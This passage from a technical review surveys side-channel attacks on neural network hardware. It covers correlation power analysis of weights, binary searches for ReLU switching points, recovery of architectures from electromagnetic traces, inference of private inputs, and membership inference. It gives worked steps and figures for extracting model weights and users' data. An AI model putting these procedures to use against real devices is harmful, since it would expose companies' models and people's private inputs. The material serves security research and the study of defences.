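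With a signal of 2 bits and noise of 4, the SNR is 0.25 and the correlation is about 0.45, so the estimate gives only about 120 traces. That estimate assumes that the wrong candidates are unrelated to the right one and that every weight's input varies freely. The gap between 120 and 200,000 traces suggests that both assumptions fail badly in a trained network.

To find a realistic noise level, the researchers simulated the conditions of *BarraCUDA*, including random weights and random inputs, and raised $\sigma$ until the attack succeeded about as often as it had on the real device. At the level they chose, $\sigma = 850$, 12.24 million traces recovered 85.76% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76.39% of the second layer's. The researchers supplied the correct values of all earlier weights in this test, so mistakes could not carry over.

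The results were much worse for a trained version of the same network, EfficientNet, even with natural images.

| EfficientNet at $\sigma = 850$, 12.24 million traces | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random inputs, earlier weights supplied | 85.76% | 76.39% |
| Trained weights, natural images, earlier weights not supplied | 33.9% | 1.74% |

If the second layer's figure refers to the same 288 weights as in the first test, the attack recovered only five of them. In the first layer of the small network, it recovered 38.3% of the weights exactly.

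The two rows of the table differ in the weights, the inputs and the treatment of mistakes, so they don't show how much of the decline is due to training alone. The percentages also count only exact matches, so a weight that is wrong only in its last bit counts as a failure, although it would hardly affect the copy. Even so, the researchers expect copying the whole network to fail even at much lower noise levels.

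Qaiss and colleagues also inferred the value of 850 from the success rate, because they could not calculate the noise from the published data. A better probe position would lower the noise, and real chips may not follow either standard leakage model exactly. The simulation also leaves out the parameters of the normalisation steps, which rescale the activations between layers. A complete copy would need these parameters.

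All the networks in the study use floating-point numbers. Many commercial networks use 8-bit integers instead, and Qaiss and colleagues think these could be easier to attack but did not test them. When a chip adds the products of 8-bit integers in a 32-bit register, as the Jetson Orin Nano does, the additions are exact and the collisions in the example above can't occur. But 8-bit networks usually round each layer's outputs to 8 bits, so each input to the next layer can take at most 256 values.

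### Many inputs for one weight

Reusing kernel weights within one inference also adds variation. In the small network, each weight takes part in 1,024 multiplications per image in the first two layers, 256 in the third and fourth, and 64 in the fifth and sixth. In the fully connected layers, each weight has only one input per image. Weight reuse therefore adds the least variation near the end of the network, where the attacker needs it most.

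In their first experiments, Qaiss and colleagues used a single fixed position for each kernel, as Horvath and colleagues had done. This worked for the small network but not for VGG-11, where some weights in the deeper layers received almost only zeros at the chosen position. They then had the attacker choose a position for each weight. The attacker uses the weights recovered so far to calculate the values that arrive at every position, and picks the position with the most distinct values across all traces.

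With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed when it used a fixed position, but produced a copy as accurate as the original when it could choose the position. The attacker chooses after recording the traces, so the choice requires no additional inferences and no control over the images. On a real device, however, the attacker has to know when the chip handles each position, and the leakage at that moment has to be measurable.

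The method can't help in fully connected layers. Many of the recovered weights in VGG-11's second-to-last layer were wrong because their inputs were always zero. These errors didn't change the network's output, because the weights were always multiplied by zero. Choosing the position also helped on ResNet-18, but the attack still failed in its second-to-last layer.

### Combining several results from a real chip

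*Kraken* uses the same property differently. Instead of choosing the best position, the attack combines several of them. In the close-range experiment on the Jetson Orin Nano, each instruction produces 16 results from the same weights at about the same time, and the attack predicts the sum of their Hamming distances:

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \mathrm{HD}(s_i, s_i')$$

Here $s_i$ is the number in a register before the instruction and $s_i'$ the number after it.

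*Kraken* gives two different averages for the number of traces this requires, 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, without explaining the difference. The researchers call the result a significant improvement on the attack by Horvath and colleagues, which they say required millions of traces, even though their own chip ran at a higher clock speed.

The researchers went on to combine results from different moments in the same trace. The chip divides the work for the first layer among four processors, each of which runs four groups of threads with the same weights but different inputs. For two such groups, the attack adds the two measurements $t_x$ and $t_y$, squares the total, and compares it with the sum of the two predictions:

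$$t_c = (t_x + t_y)^2, \qquad P_c = P_x + P_y$$

The researchers chose squaring because it worked best in their tests. In one example, they combined three results for the eighth weight of the first kernel, and the correct candidate became the top-ranked one just after 10,000 traces.

A single example doesn't show how much of this speed comes from the combination. Leaving the squaring aside, the standard model predicts no gain from adding measurements taken at different moments. If the noise at the two moments is independent, adding the measurements doubles the variance of both signal and noise, so the SNR stays the same. Adding the predictions for the 16 simultaneous results adds no noise, because those results share one measurement. The examples with two and three combined results also came from different processors on the chip, and the researchers say finding the best spot for the probe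 remains the most important factor.

Under the same model, an attacker would do better to treat each moment as a separate data point, so two moments per trace would halve the number of traces needed. *Kraken* mentions a similar method, which runs CPA on each result separately and then combines the scores, but leaves it for future work.

The attack covered only the first layer of a two-layer network and relied on setting three of every four inputs to zero. The researchers expect that an attack without these zeros would need more traces.

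In deeper layers an attacker can't set inputs to zero, but ReLU often does. If 66% of the activations are zero, as in the deepest part of the ResNet-18 example, and if they are independent, three particular inputs are all zero in about 29% of cases. An attacker who has already recovered the earlier layers could calculate which traces have all three at zero and discard the rest. Nobody has yet demonstrated this on a real device, and it would work only for weights whose inputs still vary in the remaining traces.

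## Choosing each input in the light of the last measurement

Some attacks depend on ReLU's zeros, which are mostly an obstacle to CPA. An attacker who can tell whether a neuron's output is zero can search for the input at which the output turns positive. At that point the sum the neuron passes to ReLU is zero, which gives the attacker an equation for the neuron's weights. The attacker must choose each input based on the last measurement, so watching a device in normal use is not enough.

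### The switching point of one neuron

The neuron from the earlier example has weights 3, 2 and 5 and a bias of −25. When the attacker sets the second and third inputs to zero, the total is $3x_1 - 25$. They can't see this total, but they can see whether the output is positive. They have already found that the output is zero at $x_1 = 0$ and positive at $x_1 = 16$.

| Input tried | Hidden total | Output | Switching point lies between |
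|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1 | zero | 8 and 16 |
| 12 | 11 | positive | 8 and 12 |
| 10 | 5 | positive | 8 and 10 |
| 9 | 2 | positive | 8 and 9 |
| 8.5 | 0.5 | positive | 8 and 8.5 |

This is a binary search. Each reading halves the interval, and 40 readings shrink it by a factor of about a trillion. The search closes in on $x_1^* = 25/3$, where $w_1x_1^* + b = 0$, so

$$\frac{w_1}{b} = -\frac{1}{x_1^*} = -\frac{3}{25}$$

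The same search on the other two inputs gives switching points of 12.5 and 5, and therefore ratios of −2/25 and −5/25.

An attacker who knows the inputs but can't choose them learns much more slowly. Among $N$ random inputs, the one closest to the switching point is typically about $1/N$ of the interval away. Matching the precision of 40 halvings would take on the order of a trillion observations, even if the other inputs were always zero.

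An attacker cannot work out the scale of a neuron's weights and bias from their ratios. A neuron with weights 6, 4 and 10 and a bias of −50 switches at the same points as one with weights 3, 2 and 5 and a bias of −25. In most layers the scale hardly matters, because multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number only multiplies its output by that number, and dividing the next layer's weights on that output by the same number cancels the change. In the last layer, where the network compares the scores of the classes, the wrong scale could change the answer.

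### Skipped zeros in encrypted memory

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) found the switching points from the memory traffic of an accelerator that doesn't store zeros. Even when the data are encrypted, an extra write shows that an output has turned positive.

The attacker first needs the architecture and can get most of it from the same traffic. As Mohammadi and colleagues explain, the chip writes one layer's outputs to memory and then reads them back from the same addresses as the next layer's inputs, which reveals the boundary between layers. The chip reads the weights but never writes them, so the attacker can tell them apart from the activations. The attacker can then use the sizes of these blocks and the running time of each layer to rule out most designs. For AlexNet, an image classifier, 24 possible architectures remained.

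To find the weights, the attacker sends crafted images and runs a binary search for each switching point. In a convolutional layer, a single bright pixel on a black background affects several outputs, each through a different weight. A corner pixel is a convenient place to start because, if the layer adds no border around the image, only one weight of each kernel multiplies that pixel.

The searches give the ratio of each weight to its kernel's bias. For a three-by-three kernel on a colour image, the attacker gets 27 ratios for 28 unknowns (27 weights and the bias), so only the scale is missing. The searches need hardly any repeats, because the chip either writes a value or doesn't.

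Skipping computation can also expose a network's output. *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (Wu, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) uses memory accesses to infer the output instead of the weights.

### Timing on microcontrollers

*Leaky Nets* finds the switching points by measuring time. Its experiments used an 8-bit ATmega328P, an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip. None of them has floating-point hardware, so software does the arithmetic, and its running time depends on the numbers.

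The attack on floating-point weights has two parts. The first recovers each weight's fraction bits from the time a multiplication takes. The researchers tabulated multiplication times for 128 input fractions and 128 weight fractions. They then timed an unknown weight with different inputs and picked the weight fraction whose tabulated times correlated best with the measurements. This is CPA with time in place of power, so known inputs would suffice if they varied enough.

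The second part recovers the exponents and the bias, and it requires the attacker to choose the inputs. ReLU finishes sooner for positive numbers than for negative ones. The researchers raised one input from 0 to 255 in whole-number steps and noted where the time changed. Their example neuron has five weights, but only two of them produce a change in timing when all other inputs are zero.

| Parameter | True value | Inputs during the search | Switches at | Recovered value |
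|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.260 | First varies, others 0 | 196 | 1.039 |
| Second weight | −0.209 | Second varies, first at 255 | 74 | −0.832 |
| Third weight | −0.0170 | First varies, third at 255 | 213 | −0.0679 |
| Fourth weight | 0.295 | Fourth varies, others 0 | 173 | 1.180 |
| Fifth weight | 0.0088 | First varies, fifth at 255 | 188 | 0.0352 |
| Bias | −50.9 | | | −203.7 |

The second weight is negative, like the bias, so raising only its input pushes the total further below zero. Holding the first input at 255 makes the total positive, and the second input can then bring it back down. The third and fifth weights are too small to cause a switch themselves, but they change how large the first input must be to cause one.

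The recovered values are all about four times too large because the attacker had to assume an exponent for the first weight, but the ratios between them are accurate to within 1%. Whole-number switching points alone would not always give this precision, since a switch between 4 and 5 leaves a range of 25%. The fraction bits solve this problem because the attacker then needs the switching point only to identify the correct power of two.

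A sweep from 0 to 255 doesn't depend on earlier measurements, so the attacker could plan it in advance. A binary search would need eight inputs instead of 256, but this advantage shrinks in a large layer, because one sweep works for all the neurons that share the input. The later searches depend on earlier results, since the attacker must first find a weight that can bring the neuron to its switching point. *Leaky Nets* calls its attacker passive, but assumes the attacker fully controls the inputs when recovering a model.

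In networks with small whole-number weights, the attacker can also determine the scale. For example, in a neuron with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit bias, some of the inputs switch the neuron at values of 108, 36, 18, 16 and 14. Only a bias of magnitude 108 fits all five values.

Networks whose weights are all 1 or −1 are even easier to attack. The software takes longer to subtract an input than to add it, so the timing of one inference reveals all the weights. In principle, an attacker can recover the weights without choosing or knowing the inputs, although finding the bias still takes a search.

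On a two-layer classifier of handwritten digits, the researchers recovered the floating-point weights and biases with less than 1% error and recovered those of the other two types exactly. They had to time each operation separately, and they made sure the chip's other components were idle.

The timing of floating-point operations can also expose the inputs. *Leaky Nets* cites Dong and colleagues, who used it to do this in 2019, and adds another method. The attacker times the multiplication of one unknown input by many first-layer weights, which reveals the input's fraction bits. On the ATmega328P, converting a whole number to floating point takes longer for smaller numbers, which reveals the exponent. The attack recovered the test images exactly on this chip, but the conversion leaked almost nothing on the other two chips. The attacker doesn't need access to the inputs but has to profile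 the hardware beforehand.

As a defence, *Leaky Nets* proposes a version of ReLU that always takes the same time. For an 8-bit total $z$, it calculates

$$\text{output} = \big(\sim(z \gg 7)\big)\ \&\ z$$

The shift $\gg$ fills the whole number with copies of the sign bit, and $\sim$ inverts them, leaving eight 1s if $z$ is positive or zero and eight 0s if it is negative. The operation $\&$ then keeps all of $z$ in the first case and gives 0 in the second. The steps are the same in both cases, but the number of bits set to 1 differs greatly. The researchers' t-test on power traces distinguished positive from negative totals with little more than 25 measurements.

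### Reading the state of each neuron

In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) built an attack that exploits this remaining leak. They targeted an ARM Cortex-M7 microcontroller running X-Cube-AI, the chip maker's neural network software, which uses the constant-time ReLU on 32-bit numbers.

The attack builds on methods that need no side channel. A ReLU network's output changes at a steady rate until a neuron switches, when the rate changes abruptly. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes how Jagielski and colleagues reconstructed the weights of a network with one hidden layer, using inputs crafted to bring exactly one neuron to its switching point.

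Detecting these changes requires precise confidence scores, but many products return only a label such as "cat". Later methods need only labels, although Coqueret and colleagues show that a pooling layer can make them fail. If pooling discards a neuron's output, the neuron's switching has no effect on the label. An electromagnetic trace, however, shows the state of every neuron separately, so the attacker can treat each layer as a small network.

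1. The attacker records traces for random inputs. A clustering algorithm sorts the ReLU operations into two groups without knowing which group means "active", so no profiling is necessary.
2. For each neuron, the attacker finds two inputs that produce different states, tests the input halfway between them, and continues until the two are almost identical. This takes about 40 readings.
3. Each switching point gives one equation, $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b = 0$. With enough different points, the attacker can solve for all the weights and the bias, apart from the scale.
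4. The attacker determines which side of each switching point is the active one, calculates the layer's outputs and moves on to the next layer.

Step 4 leaves only two possible combinations of signs for a layer of $m$ neurons, instead of $2^m$, because the traces also show which neurons are in the same state for a given input. The wrong combination produces false inputs for the next layer, which make that layer's equations contradict each other. In the measurements, this comparison gave the correct sign 99.7% of the time from a single trace.

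The method works beyond the first layer because it doesn't have to isolate individual weights. The attacker can't set three inputs of a deep layer to zero, but can still find two images that put a deep neuron in different states and search between them for the point where it switches. The attacker then uses the recovered earlier layers to calculate the values that reach the neuron at that point, and enters them into the equation.

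Some neurons almost never switch between on and off. If a neuron is always off, the attacker replaces its output with zero. If it is always on, ReLU has no effect, and the attacker can recover its weights together with those of the next layer. Neurons with an input that is almost always zero can require up to ten times as many queries (inferences on inputs the attacker sends) because that input rarely varies. The same lack of variation defeats CPA.

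The last layer has no ReLU, so it has no switching points. Coqueret and colleagues trained a replacement using the labels the target returned for random inputs.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 neurons | 2,059 | 142,000 | 69 | 99.5% |
| 256, 256, 256 and 64 neurons | 935,370 | 77 million | 82 | 97.2% |
| 512, 256 and 64 neurons | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 39 | 93.2% |
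| Shortened MobileNetV1 (convolutional) | 5,234 | 397,000 | 76 | 88.4% |

The last column shows fidelity, the share of inputs for which the copy and the original return the same label, correct or not. For the smallest network, an earlier attack that used only labels needed about 41 times as many queries but reached 100% fidelity. The first two networks in the table use 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 32-bit numbers on the microcontroller.

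Most of the disagreement comes from the last layer. When the original's last layer replaced the trained one, the copy of MobileNetV1 agreed with the original 99.56% of the time. The attack succeeds mostly because of the switching points, since a network trained only on the queries and their labels reached 21.1% agreement. The copy is also useful for further attacks, as more than 95% of the images that the researchers altered to fool it also fooled the original.

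Small errors still accumulate from layer to layer. In the 32-bit MobileNetV1, the largest error in a weight grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. Coqueret and colleagues did not test networks with 8-bit weights.

### Confirming each reading by majority vote

All the results in the table assume that one trace always reveals a neuron's state correctly. On the real chip, a single trace gave the right state 85.9% of the time, based on 10,000 traces and 12 neurons. The extractions are therefore simulations of an attacker with perfect readings.

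One wrong reading ruins a search, because the attacker continues in the half of the interval that doesn't contain the switching point. At 85.9%, all 40 readings are correct in only 0.2% of searches. The attacker can fix this by running the same input several times and accepting the more common answer. If a single reading is correct with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the majority of an odd number $m$ of readings is correct with probability

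$$P_m = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

| Traces per reading | Correct readings | Searches without any error | Traces per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 0.2% | 40 |
| 3 | 94.6% | 11% | 120 |
| 7 | 99.0% | 67% | 280 |
| 13 | 99.9% | 96% | 520 |
| 21 | 99.996% | 99.8% | 840 |

Even 13 traces may be too few for a wide layer. A neuron with 3,072 inputs needs about that many switching points, and around 120 of them would be wrong. Coqueret and colleagues suggest collecting extra points and solving the equations for different subsets, so that the false ones stand out. A simpler check would be to remeasure the two ends of the interval from time to time. If both give the same state, the search has gone wrong and the attacker can go back.

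Voting, like averaging, corrects random errors but not those that an input's own data cause in every repeat. The 85.9% figure comes from random inputs, whereas a search ends with totals very close to zero, whose traces might be easier or harder to read.

### Traces and noise compared with CPA

Repeating each input is essential in a switching-point search, although it barely reduces the number of recordings CPA needs. In CPA, the attacker combines all the traces before deciding on a weight. In the search, the attacker has to decide after each reading because the next input depends on that decision, and traces of later inputs come too late to correct it.

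Deciding between two states also removes the remaining noise, whereas averaging only reduces it. Forty correct readings locate a switching point to within a trillionth of the original interval, however noisy the traces were. CPA often can't separate neighbouring weights that precisely.

The search also benefits from a stronger signal. Under the Hamming-weight model, the constant-time ReLU sets either 32 bits or none. If both states are equally common, this signal has a standard deviation of 16 bits, compared with about 2.8 for a random 32-bit number, so its variance is 32 times larger.

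Apart from that, noise affects both methods similarly. The following estimate is a new calculation that assumes normally distributed noise. A success rate of 85.9% corresponds to an SNR of about 1.2. If the SNR were a hundred times lower, a single reading would be correct only 54% of the time, and the attacker would need about 1,300 votes instead of 13. The number of traces grows in proportion to 1/SNR, as in CPA. If the attacker averaged the traces before reading the state, nine traces would give the same accuracy as 13 votes.

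The main disadvantage of the search is that the number of measurements it needs grows with the number of parameters. CPA can use the same traces for every weight, as Batina and colleagues did with random inputs. In an adaptive search, the attacker tailors each input to one neuron and learns little from it about the switching points of the others. For the largest network in the table, 67 million queries at 13 traces each come to about 870 million traces. At two million a day, roughly the pace of Horvath and colleagues on the Jetson Nano, recording them would take more than a year.

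The attacker must also be able to set the inputs precisely. Halving the search range forty times requires fractional values, but many image classifiers accept only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a search along one pixel ends after eight halvings. Varying many pixels together would allow finer steps, although Coqueret and colleagues do not test their attack with whole-number inputs.

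## Attacks that need no control over the target's inputs

Attackers don't always need to choose the target's inputs. A network's architecture affects every trace, whatever data the network is processing, and choosing the input would be pointless when the victim's own input is the secret. To recover either the architecture or the input, attackers usually prepare on separate hardware and then mostly observe the target.

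### Reading the architecture from a single trace

A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and three-by-three kernels, applied at 32 × 32 positions, performs 64 × 64 × 9 × 1,024, or about 38 million, multiplications. The ReLU step after it checks only 65,536 numbers. A different input image changes the values being processed but not the number of operations, unless the chip skips zeros. The length and strength of each part of the trace therefore depend mainly on the type and size of the layer.

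These differences are so large that Maia, Xiao and colleagues could detect them with a $3 magnetic sensor placed within millimetres of a graphics card's power cable (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, 2021). The sensor takes 47,000 readings per second, so a chip running at one gigahertz completes about 21,000 clock cycles between readings. The sensor is therefore too slow to follow individual multiplications, which CPA would require. However, the card finishes each step of the network before starting the next, and its power consumption drops sharply in between, so the steps are easy to separate.

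The attack has three stages. A neural network trained for the purpose first labels each reading with a type of step, such as convolution or pooling. Other trained networks then estimate the sizes of each layer from the duration and strength of the signal. Finally, an optimisation program adjusts the estimates as little as possible until the layers fit together. For an ordinary convolution, the sizes must satisfy

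$$s_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_{\text{in}} + 2p - k}{a} \right\rfloor + 1$$

Here $s_{\text{in}}$ and $s_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output widths, $p$ is the border added on each side, $k$ is the kernel width and $a$ is the kernel's step size. Suppose the attacker knows that the images are 32 pixels wide and estimates a border of 1, a kernel width of 3, a step of 1 and an output width of 31. The formula gives an output width of 32, so the estimates are inconsistent. A kernel width of 4 would make them consistent, but the program allows only odd kernel widths because almost all real kernels have them. It therefore changes the output width to 32.

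Maia and colleagues trained their attack on 500 networks with about 71,000 steps in total. On one card, it labelled 96.8% of the readings correctly and recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. The 96.8% somewhat overstates how well the attack identifies different kinds of step, because three quarters of the readings come from convolutions, which are easy to recognise. When it labelled a reading as average pooling, a rare and short step, it was right only 37% of the time.

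The attack recovers a network's architecture but none of its weights. The researchers trained the recovered architectures of seven well-known image classifiers from scratch on the original training data, and the copies were about as accurate as the originals.

The attacker must know the size of the inputs but not their values. The attacker must also start the inference, typically with a batch of 64 to 96 images, because a single image doesn't keep enough of the card busy to produce a clear signal. Maia and colleagues suggest limiting requests to one image as a defence. An eavesdropper using this sensor would probably learn little from a card that processes other people's images one at a time.

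In the same year, Chmielewski and Weissbart used electromagnetic traces to recover network architectures from the graphics processor of a Jetson Nano. *DeepTheft*, published by Gao and colleagues in 2024, recovers architectures without a probe. It belongs to a group of attacks that read the power figures processors report to software (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026, *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*), so the attacker needs a program on the victim's machine instead of physical access.

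Architecture recovery matters less when a company adapts a public model, because the attacker can look up the design. The attacks from 2025 and 2026 described below mostly target the data instead.

### Profiling step by step

Maia and colleagues' attack relies on profiling, as do most attacks that only observe the target. Profiling moves the work with labelled inputs from the target to a copy:

1. The attacker obtains a device of the same type as the target and runs inputs or networks on it for which they know the correct answer, or label. They can choose these inputs freely.
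2. They look for the moments in the traces at which the measurements differ most between labels.
3. For each label, they store the average measurement and the size of the noise. Alternatively, they train a neural network to predict the label from the trace.
4. They record the target and choose the label that fits the trace best.

If the noise is normally distributed, the fit of a measurement $t$ to a label $c$ depends on its distance from the stored average $\mu_c$:

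$$\ell_c = -\frac{(t-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose profiling shows that products with 15 bits set to 1 give an average measurement of 50, products with 16 bits give 48, and the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5. The attacker then measures 47 on the target. The scores are −0.18 for 15 bits and −0.02 for 16, so this single measurement is $e^{0.16}$, or about 1.17, times as likely with 16 bits, which is very weak evidence.

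If the secret is fixed, like a weight, the attacker can add up the scores from many traces. But a user's picture normally passes through the network only once, so to recover it the attacker has to combine information from many moments in a single trace.

### Recovering an input when the weights are known

The single-trace attack by Batina and colleagues reverses the roles of weights and inputs in CPA. In a fully connected first layer with 200 neurons, the chip multiplies each pixel by 200 different weights. An attacker who knows those weights can treat the 200 multiplications as 200 data points. The weights vary across these data points, as CPA requires, while the secret pixel value stays constant.

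By the standard estimate for correlation power analysis (CPA), 200 data points are enough if the correlation is at least 0.36. If the correlation is weaker, the attacker can't reduce the noise by averaging, because the victim's picture doesn't repeat. The attacker also needs to know exactly when each multiplication takes place.

*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek et al., 2025) objects that an eavesdropper is unlikely to know the weights, since recovering them usually requires control over the inputs. But if every unit of a product contains the same network, an attacker could buy one, recover its weights using chosen inputs, and then eavesdrop on another unit. They would need only the first layer's weights, which are the easiest to recover. If the model is public, they would not need to recover the weights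 at all.

### Predicting one fact about an input

Liu and colleagues' own attack, ScaAR, predicts a single private attribute of the input, such as whether a medical record indicates a particular disease, rather than reconstructing the input. It doesn't require the model's weights. In the experiments, the attribute was which of ten classes a picture belonged to.

The researchers placed an electromagnetic probe near a capacitor on the circuit board. For each combination of network and dataset, they recorded one trace for each of 10,000 to 13,000 pictures. They used 90% of the traces to train a small neural network and the rest to test it. After training, the attacker therefore needs only a single trace of the victim processing an unknown input, with no averaging.

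| Device | Network under attack | Pictures | Class predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA accelerator | ResNet18 | Handwritten digits | 92.8% |
| FPGA accelerator | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 89.4% |
| FPGA accelerator | SqueezeNet | Ten classes from ImageNet | 64.5% |
| FPGA accelerator | Small fully connected network | CIFAR-10 | 54.7% |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. If the attacker knows the network's answers during profiling, the attack can also predict those answers instead of the true class. For ResNet18, it predicted them with 93.7% accuracy on digits and 92.7% on CIFAR-10.

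The result for the Raspberry Pi is surprisingly good, because LeNet5 classifies only 72.4% of these pictures correctly. A trace can contain more information about a picture than the network's answer does. But if the researchers recorded the traces class by class, a slow change in temperature could also have helped the attack, and they don't report the recording order. On the FPGA, the attack could not predict a digit's class from the traces of an untrained network, which suggests that the leak comes from the trained network's calculations.

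Liu and colleagues also measured a Raspberry Pi 5 running Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The length of the trace revealed how many tokens the model had produced, and a t-test distinguished between two possible first tokens of an answer. The tokens therefore leak, but a t-test compares groups of traces, so this result doesn't show that an eavesdropper could read an answer from a single trace.

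### When some inputs take more work

Some models do more work for some inputs than for others, so an attacker may not need a probe. *Shape and Substance* (Hadad and Guri, 2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The victim runs the model locally on private pictures, and the attacker runs an ordinary program on the same computer without administrator rights.

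Newer models such as LLaVA-NeXT cut a picture into a grid that suits its shape and add a reduced view of the whole picture. A grid of $m \times n$ pieces therefore gives

$$N = mn + 1$$

images to process. In the experiments, a portrait picture became three images and a square one five. On an Intel processor, the portrait took about 49 seconds and the square about 111. An attacker can measure this difference from the computer's general load figures, and one run is enough.

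The attacker also learns about the picture's content by counting how often the processor has to fetch data from main memory because they are not in its shared cache. Many Linux systems let ordinary programs read such counts. For square pictures, the average count ranged from 16.9 billion for random noise to 17.9 billion for synthetic X-rays.

Hadad and Guri then tested four categories, two portrait and two square. A simple classifier trained on 70% of the pictures identified the category of 84% of the rest. It never confused the two shapes, so the counter was needed only to separate the two categories of each shape, where guessing would have been right half the time. The classifier recognised all the pictures of random noise, which represented encrypted data, but only 67% of the technical drawings. All the pictures were synthetic, so the result for real documents and scans could be quite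 different.

The attacker's program runs under the victim's own user account, so on an ordinary Linux computer it can usually open the victim's picture files directly. The attack is therefore most relevant when the system blocks access to the files but not to the load figures and counters.

### Timing a processor's power-saving feature

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025) exploits a matrix multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors. To save power, the processor shuts this unit down in stages when no program is using it. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on and up to 20,000 after a long pause.

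An attacker whose program shares a processor core with the victim's model can time a multiplication in that program. If it is fast, the model has recently used the core's multiplication unit. This matters for networks whose calculations vary with the input. Some stop early when the confidence score for an answer is high enough, and "mixture-of-experts" models send each token through only some of their parts.

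Kalyanapu and colleagues consider three situations, which differ in who supplies the model's input.

| Situation | What the attacker does | Who supplies the input |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | Triggers the model and times their own multiplications | The attacker |
| Remote queries | Sends queries and times the responses | The attacker |
| Observed traffic | Times another user's requests from network packets | The user |

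Only the attacker who observes network traffic has no influence over the input. The main results come from multiplications that the attacker runs on the shared hardware. In one experiment, the attack identified the selected expert every time, with no false positives.

Shutting the unit down whenever the processor switches between programs would prevent the attack but increase power consumption by 2% to 12%. Lenovo released a firmware update in 2024 that blocks the most serious variants.

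### Testing whether a picture was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular item was in a network's training data. Membership can be sensitive, for example when the network was trained on data from patients with a certain disease. The attacker has to run the item through the network, and so must know the input, but needs only that one input rather than a varied series.

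These attacks work because networks tend to make more confident predictions on data they were trained on. A network that stops early when its prediction is confident therefore finishes processing training pictures sooner on average. Kalyanapu and colleagues used this difference to distinguish training pictures from new ones with 99.72% accuracy on an image classifier. The accuracy on a transformer was 81%.

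Sanjaya and Mishra ran the test on power traces from two microcontrollers. Their attacker never sees the network's answer but knows its architecture and the true class of the picture. The attacker trains four networks on similar data and runs them on a copy of the device, giving each network 2,000 of its training pictures and 2,000 new ones. They record each picture five times and average the results, so 80,000 recordings yield 16,000 profiling traces. On the target, five recordings of the picture being tested are enough.

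The researchers measured success as the probability that the attack ranks a random training picture above a random new one, so guessing scores 0.5. For fully connected networks on one of the microcontrollers, the scores were:

| Dataset | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Score of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 92.2% | 0.62 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 99.9% | 83.2% | 0.68 |
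| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 25.5% | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 93.9% | 19.0% | 0.91 |

The attack works best on networks that have memorised their training data and perform badly on anything else. For the CINIC-10 network, calling every correctly classified picture a training picture would be right about 87% of the time, compared with 83% for the attack. The attacker can't use this rule because they can't see the network's answer, but they can partly infer from the traces whether it was right. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only correctly classified pictures, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.69.

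More training data also weakened the attack. On MNIST, the score fell from 0.79 for a network trained on 200 pictures to 0.57 for one trained on 5,000. A company is unlikely to sell a classifier that misclassifies 81% of new pictures, so the lower scores are probably more representative of real products.

An attacker who wants to accuse a company of training on a particular picture also needs few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack found about 20% of the training pictures for the fully connected CINIC-10 network and less than 9% for every other network.

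### What profiling can't do for weights

Fillo and colleagues' experiment shows how much profiling helps when the secret is a weight. They profiled 500 random networks with 100 inputs each and stored the average measurements for each Hamming weight of the product. The profile describes how the device handles products in general, so it also works for weights that never occurred during profiling.

On the target, the attack recovered the exact 32-bit weight in 64% of attempts with 38 traces, 88% with 73 and 99% with 171. With 263 or more traces, every attempt succeeded. The most persistent wrong candidates were the true weight divided by powers of two, which have the same fraction bits as it.

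All of these traces used new, known inputs. Repeating a single input would have revealed only how many bits of one product were 1. An attacker who relies on Hamming weights needs at least seven different inputs to recover any 32-bit weight, even without noise, by the same calculation that gave a minimum of four for a 16-bit weight.

Profiling may not have saved many traces on the target either. At the five moments the attack used, the measurements had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.93 with the Hamming weight of the product. By the standard estimate, CPA needs only 13 to 34 traces when correlations are this strong. It would need more in practice because of the similar candidates, but Fillo and colleagues don't compare the two methods on the same traces.

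In theory, a profile could remove the need to know the inputs if it let the attacker read the number of 1s in both the input and the product from the same trace.

| Hidden input | Bits set to 1 in the input | Bits in the product with weight 2 | Bits in the product with weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two bit counts always match when the weight is 2 but often differ when it is 3, so the attacker can tell the weights apart without knowing any of the inputs. The inputs would still have to vary, and the attacker would need to measure two numbers accurately instead of one. Fillo and colleagues did not try this, and the noise in their measurements was two to three times larger than the difference between neighbouring bit counts.

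### When the copy differs from the target

Profiling greatly reduces the work on the target, but only because the attacker has already done it elsewhere.

| Attack | Secret | Profiling | Target | Access to the target's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Architecture | 500 networks | 1 batch | Values unknown, size known |
| Liu and colleagues | Class of a picture | 9,000 to 11,700 traces | 1 trace | Unknown |
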